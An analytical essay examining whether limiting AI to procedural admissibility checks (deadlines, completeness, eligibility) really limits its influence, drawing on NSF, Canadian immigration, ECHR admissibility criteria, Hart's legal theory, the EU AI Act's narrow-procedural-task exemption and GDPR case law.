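# Restricting AI to Procedural Admissibility Checks, and Whether This Limits Its Influence

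## What procedural checks are and why AI is confined to them

Institutions that handle many requests usually decide them in stages. A court, benefits office, research funder or visa department first checks whether a file meets the conditions for being considered, and only then decides the merits, the question the process exists to answer, such as whether a claim is right or a project deserves money. The first stage is a procedural check. It acts as a filter that can stop, return, delay or reroute a case before anyone looks at the merits. Many of these institutions now use AI for the filter and keep people for the merits. They defend this split by arguing that AI used this way has little influence, meaning that final outcomes are much the same as they would be without the AI, or with a human checker in its place.

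### One application, stage by stage

The rules of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government research funder, show the stages clearly, although nothing in them depends on AI. When a chemist applies for a grant, her university submits the proposal through Research.gov, NSF's online system. According to NSF's *Non-Award Decisions and Transactions*, software already blocks a new proposal at this intake stage if the university submitted one with the same title and investigators in the previous two weeks. The university must then withdraw the old version or change the new one.

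The procedural check comes next. NSF may refuse to accept a proposal, or return it without review, on any of eleven grounds. These include missing the deadline, exceeding the page limits, leaving out a required section and not responding to the funding call. If the chemist's proposal passes, reviewers assess the science, and an NSF programme officer makes a decision that a division director has to approve.

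If NSF turns her down, she receives the reviews and an explanation, and she can appeal, which NSF calls reconsideration. She must first ask the programme officer for clarification. She then has 90 days from the decision to ask an assistant director to review it, and that official should reply within 45 days. Her university can then appeal to the deputy director, whose decision is final. Both officials consider whether the original review was fair and reasonable in substance as well as in procedure.

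The chemist has no such route if NSF returned her proposal because it was late, left too little lead time or broke the preparation rules. NSF presumably excludes these returns because a missed deadline leaves little to argue about, though it does reconsider some others, such as a finding that the project was inappropriate for NSF. She gets an explanation but no appeal, even though no reviewer read her idea. If reviewers had read it and disliked it, she could have had the decision examined twice more.

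### What the checks test, and what happens to a case that fails

Most procedural checks fall into five kinds. A completeness check tests whether every required form, field, document or signature is there. An eligibility check tests whether the applicant or the request qualifies under the rules. NSF's graduate fellowship, for instance, excludes anyone who has completed more than one academic year of a graduate programme. A deadline check compares the submission date with the deadline. A scope check tests whether the office handles that kind of request, and a duplicate check tests whether the office already has the request or has already decided it.

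These checks need very different amounts of judgement. Checking whether a proposal arrived on time takes almost none. But NSF also returns proposals that are "substantially similar" to one it is already considering, and ones resubmitted after a rejection without substantial revision, so someone has to compare the two versions. Deciding whether research is in scope can be harder still. NSF's *Additional FAQ* for the graduate fellowship explains that several programme officers with expertise in the field screen every application that NSF returns for ineligible research, and that an applicant who picked an eligible field on the form may still fail. NSF returns hundreds of fellowship applications without review each year, counting all reasons for return.

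What happens to a failing case matters as much as what the check tests. The possibilities run from trivial to final:

- The checker flags the case, and a person decides what to do about it. The Supreme Court of India is piloting a tool like this, which looks for defects in electronic filings. A government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament, put the number of lawyers with access at 200.
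- The office returns the case for repair. Some offices set a cure period, a fixed time in which the applicant can fix the defect before rejection.
- The office rejects the case, and the applicant has to start again or give up.
- The office reroutes the case. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has a tool that approves eligibility for the most routine visitor record applications and sends all the others to officers for an eligibility review. An officer still does the background checks and makes the final decision in every case, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.
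- The case waits. Triage, which sorts cases by urgency or complexity, formally rejects nobody, but it puts some people behind others.

Suppose two offices use the same check, with the same error rate, and it wrongly reports a missing signature. If one office only flags the file, a clerk may clear up the mistake in a minute, but if the other rejects the file after the deadline, a scientist may lose a year.

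### Why institutions keep AI at this stage

Volume is the most obvious reason. India's courts had a backlog of more than 50 million cases in March 2026, and the Blavatnik School of Government (2026) at Oxford estimates that judges would need over 300 years to clear it at the current pace. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives backlogs and processing times as reasons for using AI to verify that applications are complete, assess eligibility and route simple files. The department says its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, and a separate system sorts about 4 million emails a year.

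Cost is another reason to use AI for procedural checks, but it doesn't explain why AI should stop there. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes an experiment in which AI judged merit. The lab, a funder at Stanford University, had AI agents compare letters of interest in pairs, over a thousand times, and rank them by strength. This took two days and cost about $200, against roughly $3,000 for the usual first round of human review. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the AI was about as good as the lab's generalist reviewers at spotting the projects that eventually won funding. Despite the savings, the lab intends to keep human review of every proposal, so it must have a reason other than cost for limiting AI's role.

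Consistency is another attraction of using AI. Human reviewers read the same rubric differently, as Stanford Impact Labs found, and registry clerks presumably do too. In Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), Eklavya Dwivedi, a lawyer who practises before India's Supreme Court, argued for using AI to list cases because software at least ensures "uniform scrutiny based on the codes that underpin the software". He added that the software can scrutinise only what lawyers put in their pleadings, which is not always a fair account of the dispute. He did not mention that a misreading of a rule built into the software affects every file, not just those handled by one clerk.

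AI is probably confined to procedural checks because institutions want to keep judgement, and responsibility for it, with people. The courts of Washington, D.C. adopted a policy in July 2025 under which users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool", according to D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. Missouri's social services department treats AI as an "administrative assistant" and its caseworkers as the only people who decide eligibility, AI Magazine (2026) reported. Michigan's benefits agency said of its AI case-reading tool that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). India's chief justice, Surya Kant, told a lawyer in court that the judges did not want AI "to overpower our judicial decision-making power", as Roy reported in *We Are Cautious* (2025).

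### The defence and its four premises

Officials often defend this arrangement by classifying the check as separate from the decision. IRCC's strategy lists triaging applications among the administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process", and rates the risk as low. But it puts flagging straightforward files for a faster decision in a separate, medium-risk tier, where AI informs decision-makers. The two tasks are difficult to tell apart in practice, because the department's triage systems sort applications by complexity, and low complexity is a large part of what makes a file straightforward.

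The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, published for comment in June 2026, similarly divide court work into adjudicatory and administrative functions and class the search for filing defects as administrative. Officers must normally take reasonable care to verify an AI tool's output before using it. But if a tool does only administrative work and the court's AI secretariat has certified it as reliable, the draft treats its output as verified in advance for the whole class of tasks. A separate clause still requires officers to supervise the permitted uses. The draft therefore allows less scrutiny of defect-checking because it treats the task as separate from the decision.

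India's government offers the same defence in the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), which says AI reduces friction "without touching the core of judicial decision-making". Supreme Court Observer, a site that covers India's Supreme Court, writes, "Administrative assistance does not determine the outcome of litigation."

Scholars have been more tentative. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook that grew out of work with 13 research funders, reports that funders already use AI to check eligibility and to compare proposals for similarity. Staff have traditionally handled the administrative tasks and scientific peers the content, and the handbook suggests that this division "might still serve as a line of demarcation for legitimate use of AI". But it also warns that using an algorithm to match proposals to reviewers,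 which looks like an administrative task, may change who reviews a proposal and therefore its chances of funding.

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The check establishes whether a case may be considered, not how good it is.
2. Rules fix the conditions, so it does not matter who applies them.
3. Errors at this stage are few, evenly spread and correctable.
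4. A person decides the merits.

Therefore the AI has little influence.

Officials rely mostly on premise 4, which proves little by itself. The person who decides the merits does so only for cases that reach them, so the other premises have to cover the cases that don't. If premise 2 is strictly true, a careful human clerk would have stopped exactly the same cases, and the AI has changed nothing. If it is only roughly true, the AI and the clerk will sometimes disagree, and much then depends on premise 3. Premise 1 addresses a different worry, that the check is really a judgement of quality.

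The Canadian version of the argument is stronger than most because IRCC also bars its tools from refusing applications or recommending that an officer refuse them. An AI that can only pass cases makes no wrongful rejections, at least not directly, so the argument depends less on premise 3. The tools can still affect applicants in other ways. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* lists, among the uses of these systems, picking out applications that may need additional verification, which presumably takes time.

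### Counting the errors

Testing premise 3 requires a way to count mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a filter receives 1,000 applications, of which 900 meet the conditions and 100 do not.

| | Filter passes | Filter stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the conditions | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Does not meet them | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The 45 applications in the top row that the filter stopped are false rejections. The 10 below the 855 are false passes, which the filter should have stopped. Recall is the share of cases that should pass that the filter lets through, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Even with 95% recall, a third of the applicants the filter stopped (45 of 135) had met the conditions.

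"False rejection" can also mean only the rejection of a case that would have succeeded on the merits. If the funder supports one eligible proposal in five, and the 45 are about as good as the rest, around nine of them would have won money. The two senses give very different numbers for the same filter, so it's important to know which one a study uses.

Many AI filters produce a score, such as an estimated probability that a document is missing, and stop the case when the score crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting might cut false passes from 10 to 3 but double false rejections to 90, lowering recall to 90%. Someone has to choose the setting, and a rule that merely requires the document doesn't specify which one, which already creates some difficulty for premise 2.

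A single recall figure also doesn't show how errors are distributed among applicants. Suppose 150 of the 900 qualifying applicants send in scanned paper forms, and the filter passes 80% of them and 98% of the 750 who apply online. Overall recall is still 95%, but the paper applicants, a sixth of those who qualify, account for 30 of the 45 false rejections.

False passes are easier to catch than false rejections. The person who decides the merits sees all 865 cases that got through and may notice the 10 that should not have. The 45 false rejections never reach that person, so they are found only if the applicants complain or someone reviews the rejected cases.

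## Where procedure ends and merits begin

Premises 1 and 2 of the defence both assume that some questions are procedural, that these are separate from the merits, and that rules can settle them in advance. Officials who call a check administrative rarely explain how they decided that it was. They could be relying on any of four tests:

- The reading test: a checker can answer the question without reading the substance of the case.
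- The agreement test: competent checkers always give the same answer.
- The cure test: the applicant can repair the defect without changing the claim.
- The strength test: the answer does not depend on how strong the case is.

Premise 1 needs the strength test, and premise 2 needs the agreement test. The reading test is mainly a practical substitute for the strength test, since a clerk or program that never sees the argument can't judge it. The cure test is more relevant to premise 3, because it concerns how much harm a failed check does, whatever kind of question the check involves.

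A check can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a funder considers only applicants who have published at least ten papers. Any two clerks would agree on who qualifies without reading a proposal. But if people with more papers tend to write better proposals, the rule is partly a crude judgement of quality, which the strength test should exclude.

### Six checks at the European Court of Human Rights

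The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its admissibility criteria are a good test case because they range from checking a signature to something very close to a judgment on the merits. They also dispose of most cases. The court's *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026) reports that the court dealt with 39,190 applications in 2020 and declared inadmissible or struck out 37,289 (95%).

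The table applies the four tests to six of the criteria. The entries are rough, especially in the agreement column, which is a guess based on how the court describes each criterion rather than a measurement of how often checkers agree.

| Check | Reading | Agreement | Cure | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Four-month deadline | mostly passes | mostly passes | fails | passes |
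| Exhaustion of other remedies | fails | fails | sometimes passes | mostly passes |
| Fit with the court's scope | fails | fails | fails | mostly passes |
| No significant disadvantage | fails | fails | fails | partly passes |
| Manifestly ill-founded | fails | fails | sometimes passes | fails |

Checking whether a form is signed is about as procedural as a task can be. The applicant or a representative must sign it, anyone can see whether they did, and an applicant who forgot can sign a new form if there is still time.

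Applying the deadline takes judgment, though it looks just as mechanical. Applicants have four months from the final decision in their national courts. The Strasbourg court counts calendar months whatever their length, and the period can end on a Sunday even where national law would extend it to Monday. But which decision was final depends on which national remedies the court regards as effective. Suppose a woman loses her last ordinary appeal on 1 March, asks the national court to reopen the case, is refused on 1 September and applies to Strasbourg on 1 October. Under the usual rule, the request to reopen doesn't count, and her time ran out on 1 July. If it does count, she has used only one month of her four.

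Counting the four months is easy, but choosing the starting date takes legal knowledge and sometimes a look at the complaint itself. For example, if the violation is continuing and the country offers no remedy, the four months start only when the violation stops. The deadline also shows that the cure test defines procedure poorly. An applicant cannot repair a missed deadline, yet most people would give deadlines as their first example of a procedural rule.

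Exhaustion requires applicants to first use the remedies available in their own country. The European Court of Human Rights describes this rule as "neither absolute nor capable of being applied automatically", which comes close to denying premise 2. A remedy counts only if it is accessible, could provide redress and has reasonable prospects of success, so the checker has to know how the country's courts behave. The applicant must also have raised the complaint in the national courts, at least in substance, so the checker has to compare it with what the applicant argued there. In *Kandemir v. Türkiye* (2026), the court rejected a complaint that a dismissal had harmed a man's private life because he had never made that argument in the national courts.

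The court often decides the exhaustion question together with the merits. It does this, for example, when an applicant complains that the state failed to investigate a death properly. In such a case, whether the applicant had an effective remedy is nearly the same question as whether the state violated the Convention.

The scope check determines whether the Convention covers the complaint. The court's registry, which wrote the guide, lists scope among the concepts that are harder to define than the deadline. The result usually depends on what the complaint is about rather than how strong it is, but there are exceptions. For example, the Convention's ban on torture and inhuman treatment covers only treatment above a minimum level of severity, so a checker has to judge how bad the treatment was to decide whether such a complaint is in scope.

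The registry files the last two checks under "Inadmissibility based on the merits". The "no significant disadvantage" criterion, which took effect in 2010, lets the court reject cases that are too minor for an international court. The court has often rejected disputes over about €500 or less, but the amount alone is not decisive. In *Giuran v. Romania* (2011), it found a significant disadvantage over stolen goods worth €350 because the applicant was defending his home and possessions as a matter of principle. In another case, it considered the applicant's position as a judge when deciding that a €135 fine was not significant for her.

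The significant disadvantage criterion depends less on the strength of a complaint than its heading suggests, since a legally sound complaint can still be too minor to admit. But the two are not entirely separate. In *Grozdanić and Gršković-Grozdanić v. Croatia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that a national court's refusal to hear an appeal caused no significant disadvantage because the appeal had no prospect of success.

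The court can reject any complaint as "manifestly ill-founded" if a preliminary examination of its substance shows no appearance of a violation. This covers far-fetched complaints, but also ones on which the judges ask both sides for observations and write long, detailed reasons. When they reject a complaint because a state's interference was proportionate, their reasons are the same as, or similar to, those they would give in a judgment finding no violation. The registry writes in the guide's introduction that the court rejects the overwhelming majority of applications without examining the merits, but it later describes this check as "examining the merits of the complaint". Applicants rejected on this ground therefore have the merits of their complaints examined, though not formally.

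The label "manifestly ill-founded" also covers some complaints that are simply incomplete. An applicant who doesn't supply supporting documents can have a complaint rejected on this ground, even though the documents might have shown that it had merit.

Premise 1 is therefore true of the signature and the deadline, mostly true of exhaustion and scope, and false of "manifestly ill-founded". If an institution says it confines its AI to "admissibility" but doesn't name the checks, it reveals very little about what the AI decides. The boundary between admissibility and merits can also change. European governments added the disadvantage criterion because the court had too many cases, and in 2021 they removed a safeguard that had barred the court from rejecting a case on this ground unless a national tribunal had duly considered it. Heavy caseloads, the usual reason for adopting AI filters, were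 thus also a reason for moving part of the merits into the admissibility stage.

### Rules that decide cases

American courts have argued over the same line for a different reason. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court, the court generally applies state law to substance and federal law to procedure, so judges have to decide which rules are which. In an important early case, *Guaranty Trust Co. v. York* (1945), the plaintiff sued in federal court over a right created by state law. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if the state's time limit would have barred the suit in a state court, the plaintiff could not recover in federal court either. Although a time limit looks procedural, the Court focused more on whether ignoring it would change the outcome.

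The Court drew back from this test in *Hanna v. Plumer* (1965; reproduced in FindLaw, 2024). Hanna, who lived in Ohio, blamed a car accident on a Massachusetts woman who had since died, and sued the woman's executor. She left the court papers with the executor's wife at their home, as federal rules allowed, but Massachusetts law required delivery to the executor in person. The lower courts applied Massachusetts law and ruled against her.

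The Supreme Court reversed, mainly because a valid federal rule covered the point and the federal courts had to follow it. But Chief Justice Earl Warren also explained why the *York* test could not be applied literally. He conceded that the choice of rule decided Hanna's case, but said that in that sense "every procedural variation is 'outcome-determinative'". For example, someone who follows one court's filing deadlines in another court will also lose. Warren thought it more useful to ask whether the difference between the rules would have mattered to Hanna when she was choosing a court. It hardly would have, because the state rule would only have changed how she delivered the papers.

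*York* weakens the defence of AI filters. A deadline check passes the strength test but can still decide who wins, so premise 1 could be true and the conclusion, that the AI has little influence, could be false.

*Hanna* helps the defence somewhat. If the power to end a case made a question substantive, no check would be procedural and the word would be useless. Critics therefore can't refute premise 1 just by pointing out that failed checks end cases. But Warren considered the rules from a point when Hanna could still have complied with either. That approach is reasonable for an applicant who could have followed the rule and didn't, but it doesn't help one who followed it and whom the checker stopped by mistake.

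Justice John Marshall Harlan, who agreed with the result in *Hanna* but not with all of the reasoning, thought the Court had been wrong in an earlier case with a similar problem, *Ragan v. Merchants Transfer*. The plaintiff in *Ragan* had filed his complaint in time, but he lost because a federal marshal did not serve the summons until after the state's time limit.

The American dispute also differs from the one about AI because *York* and *Hanna* compare two rules, while the defence compares an AI and a clerk applying the same rule. The defence therefore depends on how often the AI and the clerk would apply a strict deadline differently, not on how many cases the deadline ends. This is a question about premise 2.

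### Why competent checkers disagree

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) explained why people can disagree about a rule that looks clear. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. In the penumbra the rule doesn't dictate an answer, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

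In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and argued that better drafting could reduce it but never remove it. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. Someone still had to weigh quiet in the park against children's pleasure in electric toy cars, because nobody had done so when the rule was written. Guidance on interpreting the rule doesn't solve the problem, because the guidance also uses general words. Presumably the same is true of a long and careful set of instructions to a language model.

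Deciding whether a form is complete can take judgment. A form with an empty signature box is incomplete, but the answer is less clear if the applicant typed her name, signed in the wrong place or attached a scan too faint to read. In *Selahattin Demirtaş v. Türkiye (no. 4)* (2025), the government objected that the applicant had set out his complaints on attached sheets instead of in the application form. The Strasbourg court replied that the form itself described all the facts and indicated the alleged violations clearly and in substance. A program that checked for a full argument in each box might well have upheld the objection.

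Deciding whether an applicant is eligible can also require judgment. The European Court of Human Rights accepts applications from individuals and from "non-governmental organisations", but not from public bodies. A city council is clearly ineligible, but a company that the state owns or set up could be eligible or not. The court treated a municipal water company in Serbia as governmental, but it accepted that Iran's state shipping line was independent enough to apply. It looks at the company's legal status, what it does and how independent it is of the political authorities. An application form could easily record the company's legal status, but a checker would have to judge how independent it is.

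Hart also described what happens when a judge handles doubtful cases mechanically. The judge picks out a few features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treats them as the definition of a vehicle. He then has to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles, regardless of the park rule's purpose. Software that checks for fixed features works in much the same way. When its designers select the features, they make the choice that Hart said someone must make, and they make it for every future file without seeing any of them.

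Premise 2 is therefore false in the penumbra, where it does matter who applies the rule. How much this matters in practice depends on how many files fall there, which can't be inferred from Hart's argument. It could be one file in a thousand for a signature check and most files for a test of scope.

### A restriction to clear cases

A defender of AI filters can accept all of this and still defend using them in clear cases. Hart complained that American lawyers were too preoccupied with doubtful cases, and insisted that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". An institution could stop claiming that its AI does only "procedural" work and instead name particular checks that the AI may settle when the answer is clear, such as whether a proposal arrived before the deadline or whether its budget is attached. This restriction is coherent, and premises 1 and 2 are close to true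 within it.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in Hart's park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but whoever banned vehicles probably wasn't thinking of memorials. Similarly, a widow might submit a form with the box for her spouse's signature left empty. Every checker would agree that the box is empty, but rejecting the form would be silly.

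The Strasbourg court sometimes makes allowances of this kind, even for its deadline. In *Sociedad Anónima del Ucieza v. Spain* (2014), it found it too formalistic to make an applicant with two related complaints file two applications on different dates.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* contains a partial answer to Fuller. Hart wrote that the content of some rules hardly matters as long as everyone can easily identify the rule. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, or (within limits) what formalities the law prescribes for transferring property. Many deadlines, such as a funder's, exist largely to fix a date, so rejecting an excellent proposal that arrived a day late doesn't defeat the purpose of the rule. But a spouse's signature is required to protect the spouse, and the widow no longer has a spouse to protect. Fuller's objection is therefore much stronger against some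 completeness checks than against deadlines, and an institution would have to ask what each requirement is for before handing it to software.

A restriction to clear cases also needs some way to tell which cases are clear. Hart's mechanical judge went wrong here because he didn't notice, or pretended not to notice, that he had left the core. Deciding whether a file is clear is also a check, with its own doubtful cases. But the AI doesn't need to find every clear case. It could settle only the most routine files and send anything slightly odd to a person. The extra staff time would reduce the savings, but this would keep most of the penumbra away from the AI.

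Institutions might not keep to such a limit. The Strasbourg court has read "manifestly ill-founded" much more broadly than its literal meaning, which would cover only complaints that any reader could see were baseless. A single judge or a committee of three now disposes of most of the complaints that fall under the term. The meaning of "narrow procedural task", which EU law uses to describe some low-risk uses of AI, could widen in the same way.

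## How the law treats narrow procedural tasks

The European Union's AI Act contains a version of the defence. The Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many that help to decide benefit claims, job applications and court cases. But Article 6(3) exempts a system from this class on several grounds, including that it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task". The reasoning is that such a system typically doesn't materially influence the decision, which is roughly what officials conclude from the four premises.

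### The exemption, step by step

Suppose a company sells a benefits office a program that checks claims. The company, which the Act calls the provider, has to classify the program before selling it.

The provider first asks whether the program counts as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The Act therefore covers a language model that reads the claimant's documents, but presumably not a simple script that checks whether a box on a form is empty, however many claims the script stops.

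Next, the provider checks whether the program's intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, migration, the administration of justice, and essential public benefits. Research grants are not an area of their own, so many funders may not need the exemption for their filters.

A program on the list is high-risk unless it meets at least one of four conditions:

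1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the list.

Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives three examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, classifying incoming documents and detecting duplicates. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking files. The two conditions differ mainly in timing. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. A completeness check at intake could therefore qualify as both.

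Finally, the provider has to check that the system doesn't profile people, because a listed system that does is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Using a payslip to predict whether a claimant will commit fraud is profiling, but checking whether the payslip is attached isn't.

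A program that qualifies is exempt from the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider only has to document its reasoning and register the program in an EU database. Regulators can later review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

Nobody has to measure the program's influence. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that meets one of the conditions for exemption needs no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. A checker that wrongly stops one claim in five could therefore qualify as easily as one that wrongly stops one in a thousand. Premise 3, that errors are few, evenly spread and correctable, has almost no bearing on the classification, and an exempt system is also not subject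 to the accuracy rules that might have tested that premise.

The recital also describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of the decision, which seems to assume that a system can change the outcome only by changing the substance. But a completeness check can end a claim without anyone considering its substance, just as the time limit in *York* could end a lawsuit. On a literal reading, a program that wrongly rejects thousands of claims for missing documents has no material influence on any of them. A court might well focus on the word "outcome" instead and find that the program has a great deal of material influence.

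### Where the Commission draws the line

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the most detailed official attempt to define a narrow procedural task. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under the draft, a system that scores or ranks material, or sorts it into "useful" and "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not merely preparatory.

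The Commission also considers premise 4 insufficient. A provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement counts only as evidence that the task itself is procedural or preparatory, or that the system just improves finished human work.

A provider also can't obtain the exemption by dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. If the combined outputs of several components materially influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one system and none of them is exempt. For example, a module that marks benefit claims as complete might qualify alone, but not if another module uses those marks to decide which claims to pay first.

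The table gives some of the Commission's examples. The middle column groups exempt systems with systems that were never on the high-risk list, because neither kind has to meet the high-risk requirements.

| Area | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Translating claims; summarising medical reports for a case handler; suggesting which office should assess a claim | Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit; flagging possible inaccuracies or fraud; prioritising claims for income support |
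| Justice | Verifying payment of court fees; verifying powers of attorney; sorting new claims by type of case | Drafting decisions in small claims; recommending whether a case is admissible, except for technical checks |
| Recruitment | Confirming a lawyer's bar membership in an official register; scheduling interviews | Shortlisting people by fixed criteria such as years of experience; scoring applicants' answers |

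The admissibility example is the most important one for courts. A tool that sorts new cases into categories such as contract and inheritance is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a case is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. The Commission reasons that admissibility involves a substantive assessment and comes close to the final decision. The Strasbourg criteria surely include both technical checks, such as whether an application is signed, and non-technical ones, such as whether it is "manifestly ill-founded". The four-month deadline is harder to classify because its starting date can be disputed.

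When a recruiter tells a search tool to find people with certain skills and five years' experience, the Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its shortlist affects who gets considered. Yet the recruiter fixed those conditions in advance, and premise 2 implies that it hardly matters who applies them. The bar membership checker also tests a condition that someone else fixed, but it only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and leaves any problem to staff. The Commission therefore seems to care at least as much about what happens to a person who fails the check as about how mechanical the check is.

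In the Commission's benefits examples, little separates a high-risk tool from one that performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that flags possible inaccuracies in a claim is high-risk even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal. But a tool that flags incomplete forms, so that the office can return them for completion, "could" count as performing a narrow procedural task. Both tools flag a defect and cause delay. The difference is presumably that an inaccuracy casts doubt on the claimant and an empty box doesn't. However, one reviewer might treat a missing payslip as a reason for doubt, and another might treat it as a simple omission.

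According to the Commission, a completeness check on a visa file is exempt if it performs only "technical and non-interpretative operations", doesn't assess the content and doesn't determine which procedure the application follows. These conditions are close to the reading test. The exemption would cover a program that confirms that a file contains a document in the slot for bank statements, but probably not a language model that decides whether an employer's letter is an acceptable substitute. The exemption for completeness checks is therefore limited to something like Hart's core of clear cases.

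Some of the examples rely on human review despite the general rule. The summariser of medical reports is exempt partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A summary that omits one diagnosis could easily change the result, so this exemption depends on how carefully the case handler reads the reports. It's odd that the Commission is much stricter about shortlists than about summaries, since both can hide information from the person who decides.

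### Dates and registration

The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) noted. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted them by early December, so the examples could still change.

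The rules don't apply yet either. They were due to take effect for the uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Older systems may have longer. The European Commission explains that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were on the market before the rules began to apply and their design hasn't changed since. A benefits office could therefore use an old checker for several more years before its classification made any practical difference.

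The amending law also reduced the information that providers must enter when they register exempt systems. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration, but legislators kept it, describing it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers must still document why they think a system is exempt, and national authorities can ask for that assessment. The public database might show that a provider relied on the exemption, but it won't show how many people the system wrongly stopped.

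### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law, which already applies, takes a different approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For many years, an organisation could argue that Article 22 didn't apply to it if a person or another organisation made the final decision.

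The EU Court of Justice largely rejected that argument in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

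The EU court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The EU court read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, or from the bank, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

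This undercuts the claim that a tool is "only preparatory". SCHUFA's score came before the decision, a different organisation produced it, and the bank was formally free to ignore it, but none of this mattered if the bank rarely did. The GDPR test concerns how people use an output, whereas classification under the AI Act starts from what the provider intends. The same tool could therefore be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. The Commission acknowledges in its draft that exempt systems may also have to comply with the GDPR.

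*SCHUFA* applies especially strongly to a filter that stops cases. A loan officer who sees a poor credit score can still decide to lend, but if a filter closes a file and no official opens it, nobody draws on the output and the filter itself has made the decision. Article 22 protects individuals, so even if officials decide 95% of an institution's cases, a claimant in the other 5% can argue that no official decided hers.

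The court didn't define "strongly". A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but it's unclear whether an office does if its staff follow a tool's advice 70% of the time. Even a high rate of agreement may not show that a clerk relies on the tool, since a careful clerk and a good completeness checker would agree on nearly every file. Showing reliance would require knowing what the clerk would have done without the tool. The case also concerned the probability of a person's future behaviour, and the court hasn't ruled on a plain document check. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so such a check isn't excluded just because it involves no profiling. But sending a form back for a missing page may not affect the applicant significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

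The court took this further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A completeness checker could meet this standard more easily than a credit model, because it can identify the document it failed to find.

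Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and clarifying that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would make some automated decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't obviously change what counts as an automated decision, the issue in *SCHUFA*. The proposal is separate from the amending law of July 2026, which changed the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR.

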